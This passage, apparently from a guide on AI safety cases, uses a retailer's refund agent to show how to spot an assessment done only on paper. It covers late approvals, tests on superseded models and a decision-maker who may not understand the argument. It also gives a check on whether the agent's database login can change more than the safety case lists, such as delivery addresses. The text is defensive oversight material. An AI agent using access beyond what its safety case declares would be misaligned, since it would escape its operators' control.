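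### Signs of an assessment done only on paper

An assessment that changes nothing deserves suspicion. In the RobotCorp trial, the analysis changed the design, the argument and finally the decision. The refund agent began with write access to the whole order database and no daily cap, so a review that left both unchanged would probably have been a formality.

Dates and version numbers can also reveal a weak assessment. The manager may have signed the approval after the launch, or the tests may cover a model that the company no longer uses. Another warning sign is a list of gaps all rated "low risk", with no deadline and nobody responsible for closing them. The tests had no influence on the decision if no result would have made the team refuse the agent, so the team should be able to say which result would have.

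A well-written safety case is no longer good evidence that anyone understands it, because AI tools can produce a coherent document in minutes. Barrett and colleagues propose testing the decision-maker, who might have to explain the argument in plain words, defend it without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible passage written by AI. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers, but the retailer could try a simple version by asking the head of customer service where the $700 figure comes from.

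The quickest check is to compare what the agent's database login is allowed to change with what the inventory lists. Someone outside the project can do this. If the inventory lists only the refund field but the login can still change delivery addresses, the safety case leaves out something the live agent can do.
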